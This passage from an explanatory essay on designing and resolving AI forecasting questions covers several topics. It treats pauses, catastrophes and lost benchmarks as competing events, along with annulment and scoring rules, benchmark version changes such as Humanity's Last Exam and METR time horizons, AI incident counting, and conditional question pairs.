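A platform could instead move the deadline back by the length of any pause. If all progress stops during a pause and then resumes at its old pace, AI developers get five years of work whether or not a pause occurs. The best forecast is then 1 − e^(−0.20 × 5), or 63%, the same as the probability with no intervention.

A real pause would rarely stop all progress. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a two-year pause and the milestone's hazard restarts at 0.30, the best report is 67%. If the event instead only halves the hazard for two years, extending the deadline by two years overcompensates, and the best report is 66%.

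The rule also needs a final cut-off, because some pauses may never end and extinction is permanent, so the question could otherwise stay open forever. With a cut-off, a permanent competing event counts as No, and the best report returns to 52%.

### Making "something else came first" an outcome

A question can also have three outcomes: the milestone comes first, a competing event comes first, or neither happens by the deadline. The forecaster in the example would report 52%, 26% and 22%.

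*Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes a suitable format, in which exactly one option can occur and each forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%. Putting three yes-or-no questions on one page is a weaker substitute, because Metaculus does not require their combined forecasts to add up to 100%.

This rule keeps the most information. A reader can take the 52% as the actual-world probability, or divide it by 52% + 22% to get the 70% that annulment would have rewarded. The rule also rewards forecasters for foreseeing the competing event. If a pause comes first, a forecaster who gave it 26% gets a logarithmic score of −1.35 and one who gave it 5% gets −3.00, whereas annulment would have left both unscored.

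| Rule | Best report if the event is permanent | Best report if it is a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Settle as No when the event happens | 52% | 52% |
| Settle at the original deadline | 52% | 57% |
| Annul if the event comes first | 70% | 70% |
| Annul if the event happens at any time before the deadline | 63% | 63% |
| Extend the deadline by the event's length, with a final cut-off | 52% | 63% |
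| Separate outcomes | 52%, 26%, 22% | 52%, 26%, 22% |

### Why the no-intervention probability is hard to reward

If the 63% in the table comes from annulling the question, it matches the no-intervention probability only if the hazards are independent. If it comes from extending the deadline, it matches only if the pause stops progress completely and changes nothing else.

No scoring formula can remove the need for such assumptions if a pause permanently blocks the milestone. The two models described earlier produce identical records of first events but give the milestone a 48% and a 54% chance if pauses are prevented. Two forecasters who each believe one of these models assign the same probabilities to everything that could actually happen. Any rule that scores forecasts by what happens therefore gives both forecasters the same expected score for any given report, so it cannot reward one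 for reporting 48% and the other for reporting 54%.

If a pause in AI development comes first, asking a panel of experts whether the milestone would otherwise have arrived in time would reward forecasters for predicting the panel's opinion. A platform could instead use linked questions, which Metaculus calls conditional pairs. Forecasters give the chance of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. The platform then annuls the half whose condition wasn't met, so forecasters are rewarded for an accurate conditional probability.

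Kalshi has used a rule that comes closer, though for an unrelated reason. Its market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" was on whether Iran's leader would leave office. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes the clause on death: if Khamenei left solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before the death. If that price was missing or unreasonable, a committee would set a fair value. The clause was meant to comply with US laws against markets that let people profit from death (Michigan Public, 2026).

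If a contract on an AI milestone had the same clause for a pause, its holders would receive what the contract was already worth when the pause began, so the chance of a pause would drop out of the calculation. With constant, independent hazards, the fair price is 63%. In the two-world example, where fast progress makes a pause more likely, the fair price is 48%, but the true no-intervention probability is 54%. The clause therefore has the same weakness as treating pauses as censoring.

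Settling at the last traded price is also partly circular. When traders expect a pause within hours, the contract is worth whatever they last paid for it, which invites manipulation. The settlement price also depends on the exact cutoff. The Khamenei clause refers to the last price before the death, while Michigan Public reports that Kalshi's messages to users promised the last price before the death was confirmed. News of a pause could leak in the same way, and the price would move before any announcement.

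Khamenei's death in early 2026 caused a dispute even though the death clause was in Kalshi's published rules. Many traders had expected a full payout, but Kalshi settled the market at 39.5%, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the clause was also in Kalshi's filing with the US regulator, and that Kalshi still reimbursed all fees and net losses.

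The market's title probably misled people, since a leader who has died is clearly "out". Metaculus' guidelines require a question's title to match its resolution conditions to avoid this kind of confusion. They also suggest asking when a public figure will "no longer serve", so that death counts as leaving office. An AI question titled "Will we have AGI by 2030?" could mislead people in the same way if its conditions void it after a pause in AI development.

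### "Late" and "never" in Metaculus' general-AI question

Metaculus' main question on general AI, with its estimate of 15 April 2030, requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to unmask it, and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a test of expert knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question.

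The rules of Metaculus' question, as reproduced by a linked Manifold market, have no clause about extinction, a collapse of society or a pause. A temporary pause is easy to handle because it would only delay the date the question asks for. A permanent obstacle is harder to handle. When a date question has an open upper end, forecasters can put some of their probability beyond the last date shown, and staff can settle the question there. Metaculus did this when a SpaceX booster failed to fly by 29 March 2022, the last date in that question's range. A permanent ban on advanced AI would presumably lead to the same result, but staff could also annul the question on the grounds that the ban overturned one of its assumptions.

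In February 2025, the range of Metaculus's general-AI question ended in December 2199. The forecast had a median of April 2030, an upper quartile of April 2038, and a 1.7% probability beyond the end of the range. That 1.7% covers three different possibilities: general AI arrives after 2199, it is impossible, or a catastrophe or ban prevents it forever. Ending the range earlier would let staff settle the question sooner, but it would group more late arrivals with "never".

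The 1.7% looks too small to include everyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with its own definition of AGI, put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80–90%. It attributed the rest to catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and called the estimate very uncertain. Metaculus users may be more optimistic, but some may also be forecasting when AGI will arrive on the assumption that it does.

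Even the median depends on whether the dates on Metaculus cover all futures or only those in which general AI arrives. Suppose they cover only futures in which it arrives, and the chance that it never arrives is 15%. The median across all futures is then the date by which 59% of those arrivals have happened, since 59% of 85% is about 50%. Judging by the February 2025 quartiles, that would move the median from 2030 to 2032 or 2033. Metaculus could remove the ambiguity by adding a separate question on whether general AI will ever arrive and telling forecasters to place their probability of "never" beyond the end of the date range.

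An average date is even more sensitive to how "never" is recorded. Manifold's copy of the question has a range ending in 2100 and shows an expected date in 2036. If a trader gives "never" a 10% chance, recording it as 2100 instead of 2030 adds about seven years to the average.

### Questions that assume extinction or survival

Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die. In October 2025, the estimate from 71 forecasters was February 2046. This is a median among only those futures in which such an extinction happens, not a forecast that humanity will die out in 2046. The forecasters may consider those futures very unlikely. On a related question, the estimate was only a 2% chance that AI would cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

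Forecasters also can't earn a score on this question. If AI has not caused extinction by 2300, the condition is false and Metaculus would annul the question; otherwise, nobody is left to receive a score. The median forecast in January 2025 was similar, at March 2046, but the upper quartile was 2101, compared with 2086 in October. Nobody will be able to use the outcome to judge which forecast was better.

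Forecasters answering the 33 questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) should suppose that AGI has not caused human extinction, unless a question indicates otherwise. One exception is will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), on which 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance in October 2025.

The assumption that humanity survives hardly matters for someone who agrees with the 2%. A 50% chance of some development five years after AGI, given survival, becomes a 49% chance without that assumption. But the Metaculus staff member who announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* personally put the chance of doom at around 60%. If that meant extinction within the five years, the same 50% would become 20%. According to the announcement, the assumption was meant to help plan for the futures in which humanity survives, not to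 predict that it would.

The extinction question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, which allows a full five years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. If AGI arrives later, staff will have to extend the date, because settling the question as No in 2036 would be too early, before the five years had passed.

### How often questions go wrong

Some questions fail for more ordinary reasons. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions for the forecasting company FutureSearch in autumn 2025, all due to resolve by the end of the year. Other AI agents settled them in January 2026. An expert forecaster then carefully settled a random 100 of them and compared the results with the agents'.

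The expert found that three of the 100 questions needed annulling. The AI agents had caught only one of these, and had given the wrong answer to two other questions. After adjusting for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling and that the agents settle 4.9% incorrectly. They put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. This is weak evidence that the AI agents write better questions, because the plausible range for the agents' annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, and Metaculus questions often stay open for years instead of months.

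All three questions lacked the data to settle them. In two cases, the sources named in the question had never published the necessary figures. In the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Only the risk of an interruption like the shutdown grows with time. If 1% of questions lose their source every three months, about 18% will lose it within five years. The 1% rate is very rough because it rests on a single case, but it suggests that long-range AI questions need a replacement source more than short-range ones do.

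The AI agents also annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, although the estimated rate implies nearly 60. If agents like these settle questions about AI milestones, an annulment clause may have less effect than its wording suggests. Forecasters who expect an agent to settle a question as No after a pause would do better to report something closer to the actual-world probability.

Wrong settlements matter most for unlikely events. If a milestone has a 2% chance and there is a 2% risk of settling the question incorrectly, the best report is 3.9%, almost double the true probability. If the milestone has a 52% chance, the same risk barely changes the best report.

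The expert needed an average of 13 minutes to check each question, even with help from AI. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. According to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, many Metaculus questions still end ambiguously even though moderators check each one before publication.

### A vague question rewritten

"Will AI reach human level within five years?" leaves almost everything open. The following version uses separate outcomes:

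> Which of these outcomes will describe the period from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031 (UTC): (1) an AI system reaches the milestone before any pause begins; (2) a pause begins, and an AI system reaches the milestone afterwards; (3) a pause begins, and no AI system reaches the milestone; (4) no pause begins, and no AI system reaches the milestone; or (5) a catastrophe happens before any AI system reaches the milestone? Outcome 5 overrides outcomes 2, 3 and 4. An AI system reaches the milestone when it completes, without human help, at least 90 of 100 paid remote-work jobs to a professional standard. An evaluator independent of the developer must draw the jobs at random from a large public freelance site, and reviewers who do not know whether a person or an AI did the work must judge the results. The milestone is dated to the day the system finishes the last job, and the evaluator must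 publish the results by 30 June 2032. A pause begins on the first day that binding rules in both the United States and China forbid companies to train any AI system with more computing power than the largest one already trained. The rules must stay in force for at least 90 days, which may end after the deadline. Voluntary delays and bans in only one country do not count, and a pause does not change the deadline. A catastrophe happens when one event, or a connected series of events, has killed at least 10% of the world's population within 12 months. A catastrophe that AI causes does not by itself show that an AI system has reached the milestone. Forecasters should give outcome 5 the probability they believe, even though nobody may be left to score it. If the freelance site closes, evaluators should use the largest remaining site. If no evaluator runs the test during 2031, and no AI system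 has passed it earlier, three experts named before the question opens will decide by majority vote whether any system would have passed by the deadline, and when. If they cannot reach a majority by 31 December 2032, Metaculus will annul the question.

The definition of the pause excludes small events such as Anthropic's six-week delay. A forecaster who thinks voluntary delays will matter can allow for them when dividing the probability between outcomes 1 and 4. The 10% threshold for a catastrophe is arbitrary, and researchers might still reach the milestone after a disaster of that size. But the question ends once the threshold is met, so nobody has to judge whether civilisation will recover.

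The rules name three experts so that losing a data source does not lead straight to annulment. If evaluators stopped testing because AI had obviously passed the threshold, annulment would discard the futures in which the milestone had happened. Metaculus already appoints Resolution Councils to settle its most important questions. Naming the experts in advance also avoids having to find a judge later, as happened with a 2016 bet about cultured meat in restaurants. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what "regularly sells" and "restaurant" meant, so the dispute went to an arbiter.

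Suppose the milestone's hazard is 0.20 a year, that of a single two-year pause in all progress is 0.10, and that of a catastrophe is 0.02. The forecaster would report:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Milestone before any pause | 49.9% |
| 2. Milestone after a pause | 5.1% |
| 3. Pause, no milestone | 18.4% |
| 4. No pause, no milestone | 20.2% |
| 5. Catastrophe first | 6.4% |

Outcomes 1 and 2 add up to an actual-world probability of 55%. The chance of the milestone given that neither a pause nor a catastrophe comes first is 49.9 / (49.9 + 20.2), or 71%. If pauses and catastrophes were both prevented, the probability would be at least 55%, assuming that a pause never speeds up progress. It would be at most 80%, the combined probability of every outcome except outcome 4. Choosing a figure within that range depends on judging how close the milestone was when the pause or catastrophe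 came.

Few people will read five paragraphs of rules before making a forecast. An author with room for only one extra sentence could keep the yes-or-no format, define the milestone, and add: "This question resolves as No if anything, including a pause or a catastrophe, prevents the milestone or delays it beyond 31 December 2031." The forecaster in the example would then report 55%.

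## Changed benchmarks, changed definitions and incident counts

A problem with its measure can also undermine a question while AI development continues as normal. If the organisers of a test stop running it, the capability may still arrive without anyone confirming it, which is censoring. If they replace the test, forecasters are answering a new question. If a system meets the written criteria but nobody would call it the milestone, the measure was faulty from the start.

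### A prize that no longer exists

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner launched an annual contest of this kind in 1990, with a one-off silver prize for the first program the judges could not distinguish from a person. Nobody won that prize. The organisers last used the traditional format in 2018. In 2019, members of the public chatted with programs they knew were programs. In November 2020, BBC's *Robot Bores* called the contest "now defunct".

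Less than a year later, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on Metaculus. Only five people made a forecast, and their median was July 2031. Staff resolved the question as Ambiguous in March 2025. Annulment seems a better fit under Metaculus' own definitions, since the facts were clear and only the assumption that the contest would continue had failed. Forecasters receive no score under either resolution, which is reasonable because the end of a contest is not evidence about chatbots.

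A capability can still arrive after the test for it is lost. Suppose the hazard of the capability is 0.20 a year, and the hazard of losing its only accepted test is 0.10. The chance that a system passes the test within five years is then 52%, but the chance that the capability arrives in that time is 63%. When the competing event was extinction or a permanent pause, the 63% described an imaginary world in which nothing intervened. Here it is a forecast about the actual world, because developers can keep improving chatbots after a contest closes.

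The 63% figure is based on the assumption that the loss of the test is unrelated to progress. If organisers tend to retire tests that AI is about to pass, the figure should be higher. It would be at most 78%, if a system would have passed every lost test before the deadline.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users about a system that passes four tests. Three are a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university entrance exam) and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. For the other, the system must reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would win the silver Loebner Prize. Nobody has to award the prize, so the question could still be resolved after the contest ended.

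The wording still doesn't settle which test applies, because the contest's rules kept changing. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003, and 25 minutes with each pair from 2010. A commenter in the online discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* accepts that AI has passed a five-minute version, but sees value in Metaculus' stricter one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, written in 2023, assumes the 2018 rules, under which a program had to fool at least half of four judges. It argues that this is the hardest of the four requirements, because judges can look for a weakness and keep probing it.

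Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail under those rules. If each judge can only guess, the chance that at least two of the four guess wrong is 11/16, or 69%. The chance of passing two such contests in a row is 47%, so whoever settles the question has to decide what "reliably" means. A program can also fail by answering questions that most people can't. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot that won the 2018 bronze medal, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea".

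Forecasters on the weakly general question therefore have to predict both how good AI will become and whether somebody will organise a suitable test. Metaculus showed an early estimate of 11 December 2026 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The estimate was 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 3 September 2027 in mid-2026. At least part of the remaining wait may be for a test rather than for better technology, although one trader on a related Manifold market was betting against an early date because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system.

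Changing the test changes the forecast date considerably. In October 2025, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. That was 19 months later than the estimate for the weakly general system at the time, even though that system must also pass three other tests.

### One exam, several versions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced it in January 2025 with 3,000 questions. Since then the name has covered several different tests:

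| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-preview | January 2025 | The original version |
| Final version | April 2025 | 2,500 questions, after the removal of errors and of answers that were easy to find online |
| HLE-Rolling | September 2026 | More corrections, and harder questions in place of some easy ones |
| HLE-Diamond | By October 2026 | 1,000 refined questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

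The history comes mostly from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The final version appears in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a separate revision that sorts the exam's defects by type, such as missing conditions and incorrect official answers.

These revisions can raise or lower scores. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a system that gets everything right scores about 90%, and correcting the answers raises its score to 100%. Replacing easy questions with harder ones can lower scores. Suppose a system answers 1,500 of 2,500 questions correctly, for a score of 60%. If the organisers replace 200 of the questions it got right with harder ones, and it can answer only 40 of those, the same system's score falls to 53.6%.

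Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, ran only the 2,158 text questions of the older exam. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, and Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on the two are "not directly comparable". A model that cannot process images receives only the text of those 272 questions but is still marked out of 1,000, so it can't score above 73% unless it guesses some of the image questions correctly.

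In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 53% for Claude Fable 5 on the older exam. In October, when it announced a new index, the company reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. These scores come from different versions of the exam, so the 15-point difference does not measure a gain over four months, and the two scores do not belong on one trend line. To connect them, someone would have to run several models on both versions and see how their scores correspond.

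A score can change even if the questions stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis began using a newer AI model to mark answers on this exam and two other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that improvements to marking across the tests it updated that month raised scores slightly. Its overall index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, and none of the nine tests in the November version appeared in the same form in the January version. A forecast such as "An AI will score 80 on the index by 2028" is therefore well defined only if it names a version.

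### A faster trend from a revised measure

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. Forecasters extend the trend in how quickly this horizon doubles to estimate when AI will be able to do much longer projects.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Daniel Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Eli Lifland). One reason was that METR had moved from version 1.0 of its measure to version 1.1, which showed a faster trend. The other two were that new models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024 and that the group had re-examined the existing data.

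Small differences in doubling time add up over a long extrapolation. If the horizon is 10 hours and the threshold is 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, reaching the threshold takes log₂(200), or about 7.6, doublings. That is 42 months at the old rate, 34 at Lifland's new rate and 31 at Kokotajlo's. The new rates make the forecast date 8 to 11 months earlier, partly because METR changed how it measures existing systems.

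Version 1.1 may well be the better measure, in which case the earlier forecast was too slow. But a reader who attributes the whole revision to recent AI progress will overestimate how much that progress has sped up. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not estimate how much each reason contributed to the revision. Fitting a trend to the same models under both versions would isolate the effect of the new measure.

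Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He did not change the milestone's definition. On a simple exponential trend, the lower threshold removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which would take about six months at his new rate.

### Passing the test without being the milestone

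The rules of the weakly general question define a system that passes its four tests as "an artificial general intelligence". Few people would use the term so loosely, and the question's title describes the system only as "weakly general". Metaculus' harder question on general AI has a similar problem. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very thinly traded market, the price implied a 76% chance that the harder question's criteria would be met by a system that the market's creator would find it absurd to call AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether any fundamental limitation would stop the system from, for example, running a company or developing new medicines.

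Taken at face value, this changes what Metaculus' median date means. There is a 50% chance that some system will have met the criteria by then, but only a 24% chance that the first system to meet them will be AGI. If that 24% is the same whether the criteria are met early or late, there is a 12% chance that a real AGI will have resolved the question by the median date. The chance that AGI will exist by then is somewhat higher, because it could arrive after a weaker system had already resolved the question, or exist without anyone having tested it.

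A fallback test or a fixed version does not help here because the measure is working as written. It is better to describe the forecast as a forecast about the tests. Scale Labs does this for its own exam, cautioning that high accuracy would not by itself suggest "artificial general intelligence".

### Versions, fallbacks and panels

A question's author can prevent many of these problems by naming a version, a fallback source and a panel of judges, but each of these has drawbacks.

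Naming a version means specifying, for example, the 2,500-question exam of April 2025, without tools, marked by the AI model that Scale Labs uses. This keeps the scores comparable, but any mistakes that experts find later stay in the exam, and developers may train new models on the published answers. The marking model may also become unavailable, as happened to Artificial Analysis with two other tests. If researchers move on to a newer exam, somebody has to pay to keep running the old one. Running the exam on Claude Fable 5 cost Artificial Analysis about $2,200, which a forecasting platform could afford for a few important questions but not for every new model.

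A fallback source lets a question resolve even if the original disappears. Metaculus' general-AI question accepts a Turing test that is "sufficiently similar" to the one it describes if administrators think it is well designed, according to a copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* refers to a test run by a site for long-term bets, and allows "an equivalent test" if the site no longer exists. However, forecasters then also have to predict which test will be used. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of passing the original test and a 60% chance of passing an easier substitute. If there is a 30% chance that staff have to use the substitute, the best forecast is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 46%.

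A panel can deal with events that the question's author did not foresee, but forecasters must trust it. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve Yes only if "industry experts" agreed. One user wanted to bet but refused to accept that rule, considering such experts biased. Unnamed experts are probably the worst kind of panel, since nobody can check their record in advance. Even a good panel takes time, and its members may disagree about what the milestone means as much as forecasters do.

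It makes sense to use the named version, the fallback and the panel in that order. The named version settles the question for as long as anyone runs it. If nobody has run it for, say, a year, the fallback takes over, and the panel decides only if both are gone. The question writer should also specify whether the panel is judging if a system would have passed the original test or if it deserves the milestone's name. Otherwise the panel can end up answering a different question without anyone noticing.

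### Incidents before a withdrawal

Some forecasts are about how often something will happen, such as how many accidents an AI system will cause. Statisticians call these repeated events "recurrent events", and they call an event that ends the series a "terminal event". The terminal event is death for a patient who keeps returning to hospital, and for an AI system it could be the company withdrawing it from use.

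The expected number of incidents by time t is:

∫₀ᵗ S(u) r(u) du

S(u) is the chance that the system is still in use at time u, and r(u) is the rate of incidents while it is. In a very short interval du, the system contributes r(u) du incidents on average if it is still in use and none otherwise. The integral adds up these contributions.

Suppose a system causes 10 incidents a year while in use, and the hazard of withdrawal is 0.5 a year. The expected number of incidents over two years is 10 × (1 − e^(−1)) / 0.5, or 12.6, with 7.9 in the first year and 4.8 in the second. Multiplying 10 by two gives 20, which is correct only if the hazard of withdrawal is zero.

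The actual number could be far from 12.6. There is a 37% chance that the system stays in use for the full two years and causes an average of 20 incidents. If it is withdrawn earlier, the average is 8.4. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is about 8, compared with 3.6 for a simple process with the same mean and no uncertainty about withdrawal. A forecast with a narrow range around 12.6 therefore ignores the main source of uncertainty, which is whether and when the system will be withdrawn.

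Incidents may themselves lead to withdrawal. Suppose each incident has a 5% chance of causing the company to withdraw the system. At 10 incidents a year, the withdrawal hazard is again 0.5 and the expected number is still 12.6. If the system is twice as dangerous, with 20 incidents a year, the withdrawal hazard doubles to 1.0 and the expected number is 20 × (1 − e^(−2)) / 1.0, or 17.3, which is only 37% higher.

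The same process can make systems seem to be getting safer. Suppose half of all systems cause 5 incidents a year and have a withdrawal hazard of 0.2 a year, while the other half cause 15 and have a hazard of 0.8. After two years, companies have withdrawn most of the more dangerous systems, and the average among those still in use has fallen from 10 incidents a year to 7.3, although no individual system has improved. The expected number of incidents per original system over the two years is 11.6, whereas a calculation using the average rate and average hazard would give 12.6.

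A pause in AI development is not usually a terminal event for incidents. If governments stopped developers from training new systems, people would continue to use the existing ones, perhaps in greater numbers. A forecaster who thinks a pause is likely should lower their probability for a milestone, but may have no reason to lower a forecast of incidents over the next year.

### Exposure and reporting

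The number of incidents in a public record is roughly the amount of use times the rate of incidents per use times the share of incidents reported. Suppose use doubles, the rate per use falls by 30%, and the share reported rises from 20% to 30%. The recorded count is then 2 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.1 times as high, even though each use has become safer.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, relies on people to submit reports and editors to review them, so its count for a given year can keep rising after the year ends. Stanford University's AI Index report for 2024 gave 123 incidents for 2023. The following year's report gave 233 for 2024 and described this as an increase of 56%, which implies about 149 for 2023, probably because editors had added older incidents in the meantime. Comparing the two figures as first published would give an increase of 89%.

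The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and group those about the same event. This makes it faster and broader than a collection edited by hand, but its count depends on what journalists choose to cover. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm but did not. A forecast of "the number of AI incidents in 2027" could therefore resolve very differently depending on whether it uses the monitor or a hand-edited collection.

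The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, which began to apply in August 2025.

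The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay will affect official incident counts more than any plausible change in safety. If 120 incidents a year fall under the rules and companies report only when they have to, the authorities will receive about 10 reports in 2027 and 120 in 2028. A forecaster who had expected the original start date would greatly overestimate the 2027 count, even if they had predicted the number of incidents correctly.

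### A forecast of 2,000 legal claims

In October 2025 the research company Gartner predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because of insufficient guardrails. The number of claims can differ from the number of deaths. Four relatives or companies might bring separate claims over one death, while many deaths will lead to no claim because the family does not know that AI was involved. Two thousand claims could therefore follow from 500 deaths or from several thousand.

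The forecast also depends on how widely people use AI in medicine, transport and other settings where a mistake can kill, and on how readily lawyers blame AI for deaths. A few large court awards could multiply the number of claims even if the number of deaths stayed the same. Claims usually come months or years after a death, so those filed in 2026 partly reflect the systems people used in 2024 and 2025. Withdrawing a dangerous system would reduce new deaths at once, but claims over earlier deaths would keep arriving.

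Gartner assumes in its prediction that guardrails will remain insufficient. If governments or companies respond to the first deaths with stricter controls, the number of claims could stay below 2,000 even if Gartner was right about the danger. To check the forecast, somebody would also need a definition of "death by AI" and a way to count claims in many countries' courts.

A narrower question would be easier to settle: "How many incidents that happened in 2027 and caused at least one death will the AI Incident Database list on 30 June 2028?" The later counting date allows time for late reports, and naming the database makes clear which record to use. The count would still depend on how fully incidents are reported as well as on how dangerous AI is. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI is becoming safer also needs an estimate of how much people used it in 2027.

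## Conditional questions and conditional markets

Gartner's prediction about legal claims assumes that guardrails will remain insufficient. A conditional question states such an assumption explicitly, as in "If no government tightens its rules on AI, how many claims will there be?" Forecasters can then answer a second question for the case where a government does tighten its rules.

### How a conditional pair works

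Metaculus builds a conditional pair from two existing questions. The parent, which must be a yes-or-no question, is the condition, and the child is the event forecasters want to know about. Each forecaster gives one forecast for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. After staff resolve the parent, they annul the forecast for the case that didn't occur. The other forecast is scored like any ordinary forecast when the child resolves.

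When Metaculus (2023) launched conditional pairs, its example was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion in market value by 2025 (the "child" question), depending on whether Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024 (the "parent"). Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing missed 5% and Alphabet fell below $1 trillion, someone who had given those figures would get a Brier score of 0.31 for the 44% forecast, and the 56% forecast would not be scored. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a date or a number, so forecasters can also predict when a milestone will arrive.

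The two forecasts have to be consistent with the forecaster's other beliefs. If Bing has a 20% chance of reaching 5%, the overall chance of Alphabet's fall is 0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 44%, or about 46%. Whatever Bing's chance is, the overall chance must be between 44% and 56%. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends this calculation as a way for experts to find out what they think. In its example, an expert first guesses 10%, but the conditional estimates imply 13%.

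### A pair for a pause and a milestone

Suppose again that the hazard of the milestone is 0.20 a year, that the hazard of a single two-year pause is 0.10, and that the deadline is five years away. The child is "Will an AI system reach the milestone by the deadline?" Two similar parents produce very different forecasts:

| Parent | Milestone if yes | Milestone if no |
|---|---|---|
| A pause begins by the deadline | 48% | 63% |
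| A pause begins by the deadline and before the milestone | 21% | 70% |

Both pairs imply the same overall chance of 57%. But under the first wording, a pause seems to lower the chance of the milestone by only 15 points, because a pause that begins after the milestone also counts as Yes. In about 70% of the futures with both a pause and a milestone, the milestone comes first. The second wording leaves those futures out of the "if yes" forecast, so it better suits readers who want to know how likely the milestone is once a pause has begun.

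With the definitions of a pause and a milestone from the model question given earlier, the pair could read:

> Parent: Will a pause begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, before any AI system has reached the milestone? If a system reaches the milestone first, the parent resolves No, even if a pause begins later. Child: Will an AI system reach the milestone by 31 December 2031?

A catastrophe that came before both events would resolve the parent and child questions as No, so the "if no" forecast should allow for it. The parent also needs a minimum length for the pause. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of a Metaculus question, counts a pause of any length. If used as a parent, it would put one-week and five-year pauses in the same branch.

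### Extinction forecasts that assume advanced AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The median among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%. Their median without that assumption had been 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters also gave 1% when told to assume "transformative AI", meaning AI accompanied by a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record.

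The comparison is slightly inexact because the original question covered only extinction caused by AI, while the survey question covered extinction from any cause. The difference probably matters little for the superforecasters, who considered extinction from nuclear war about a tenth as likely as extinction from AI.

The two figures imply that the superforecasters doubted general AI would arrive by 2070. If it has probability p of arriving by then and the risk is then 1%, the total risk is at least p × 1%. Since they put the total at 0.225%, p is at most 22.5%. This bound is rough because medians from different questions may not be exactly consistent. For a reader who trusts the superforecasters' judgement of the danger but considers general AI by 2070 nearly certain, the 1% is the relevant figure.

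### Questions chosen for what they would reveal

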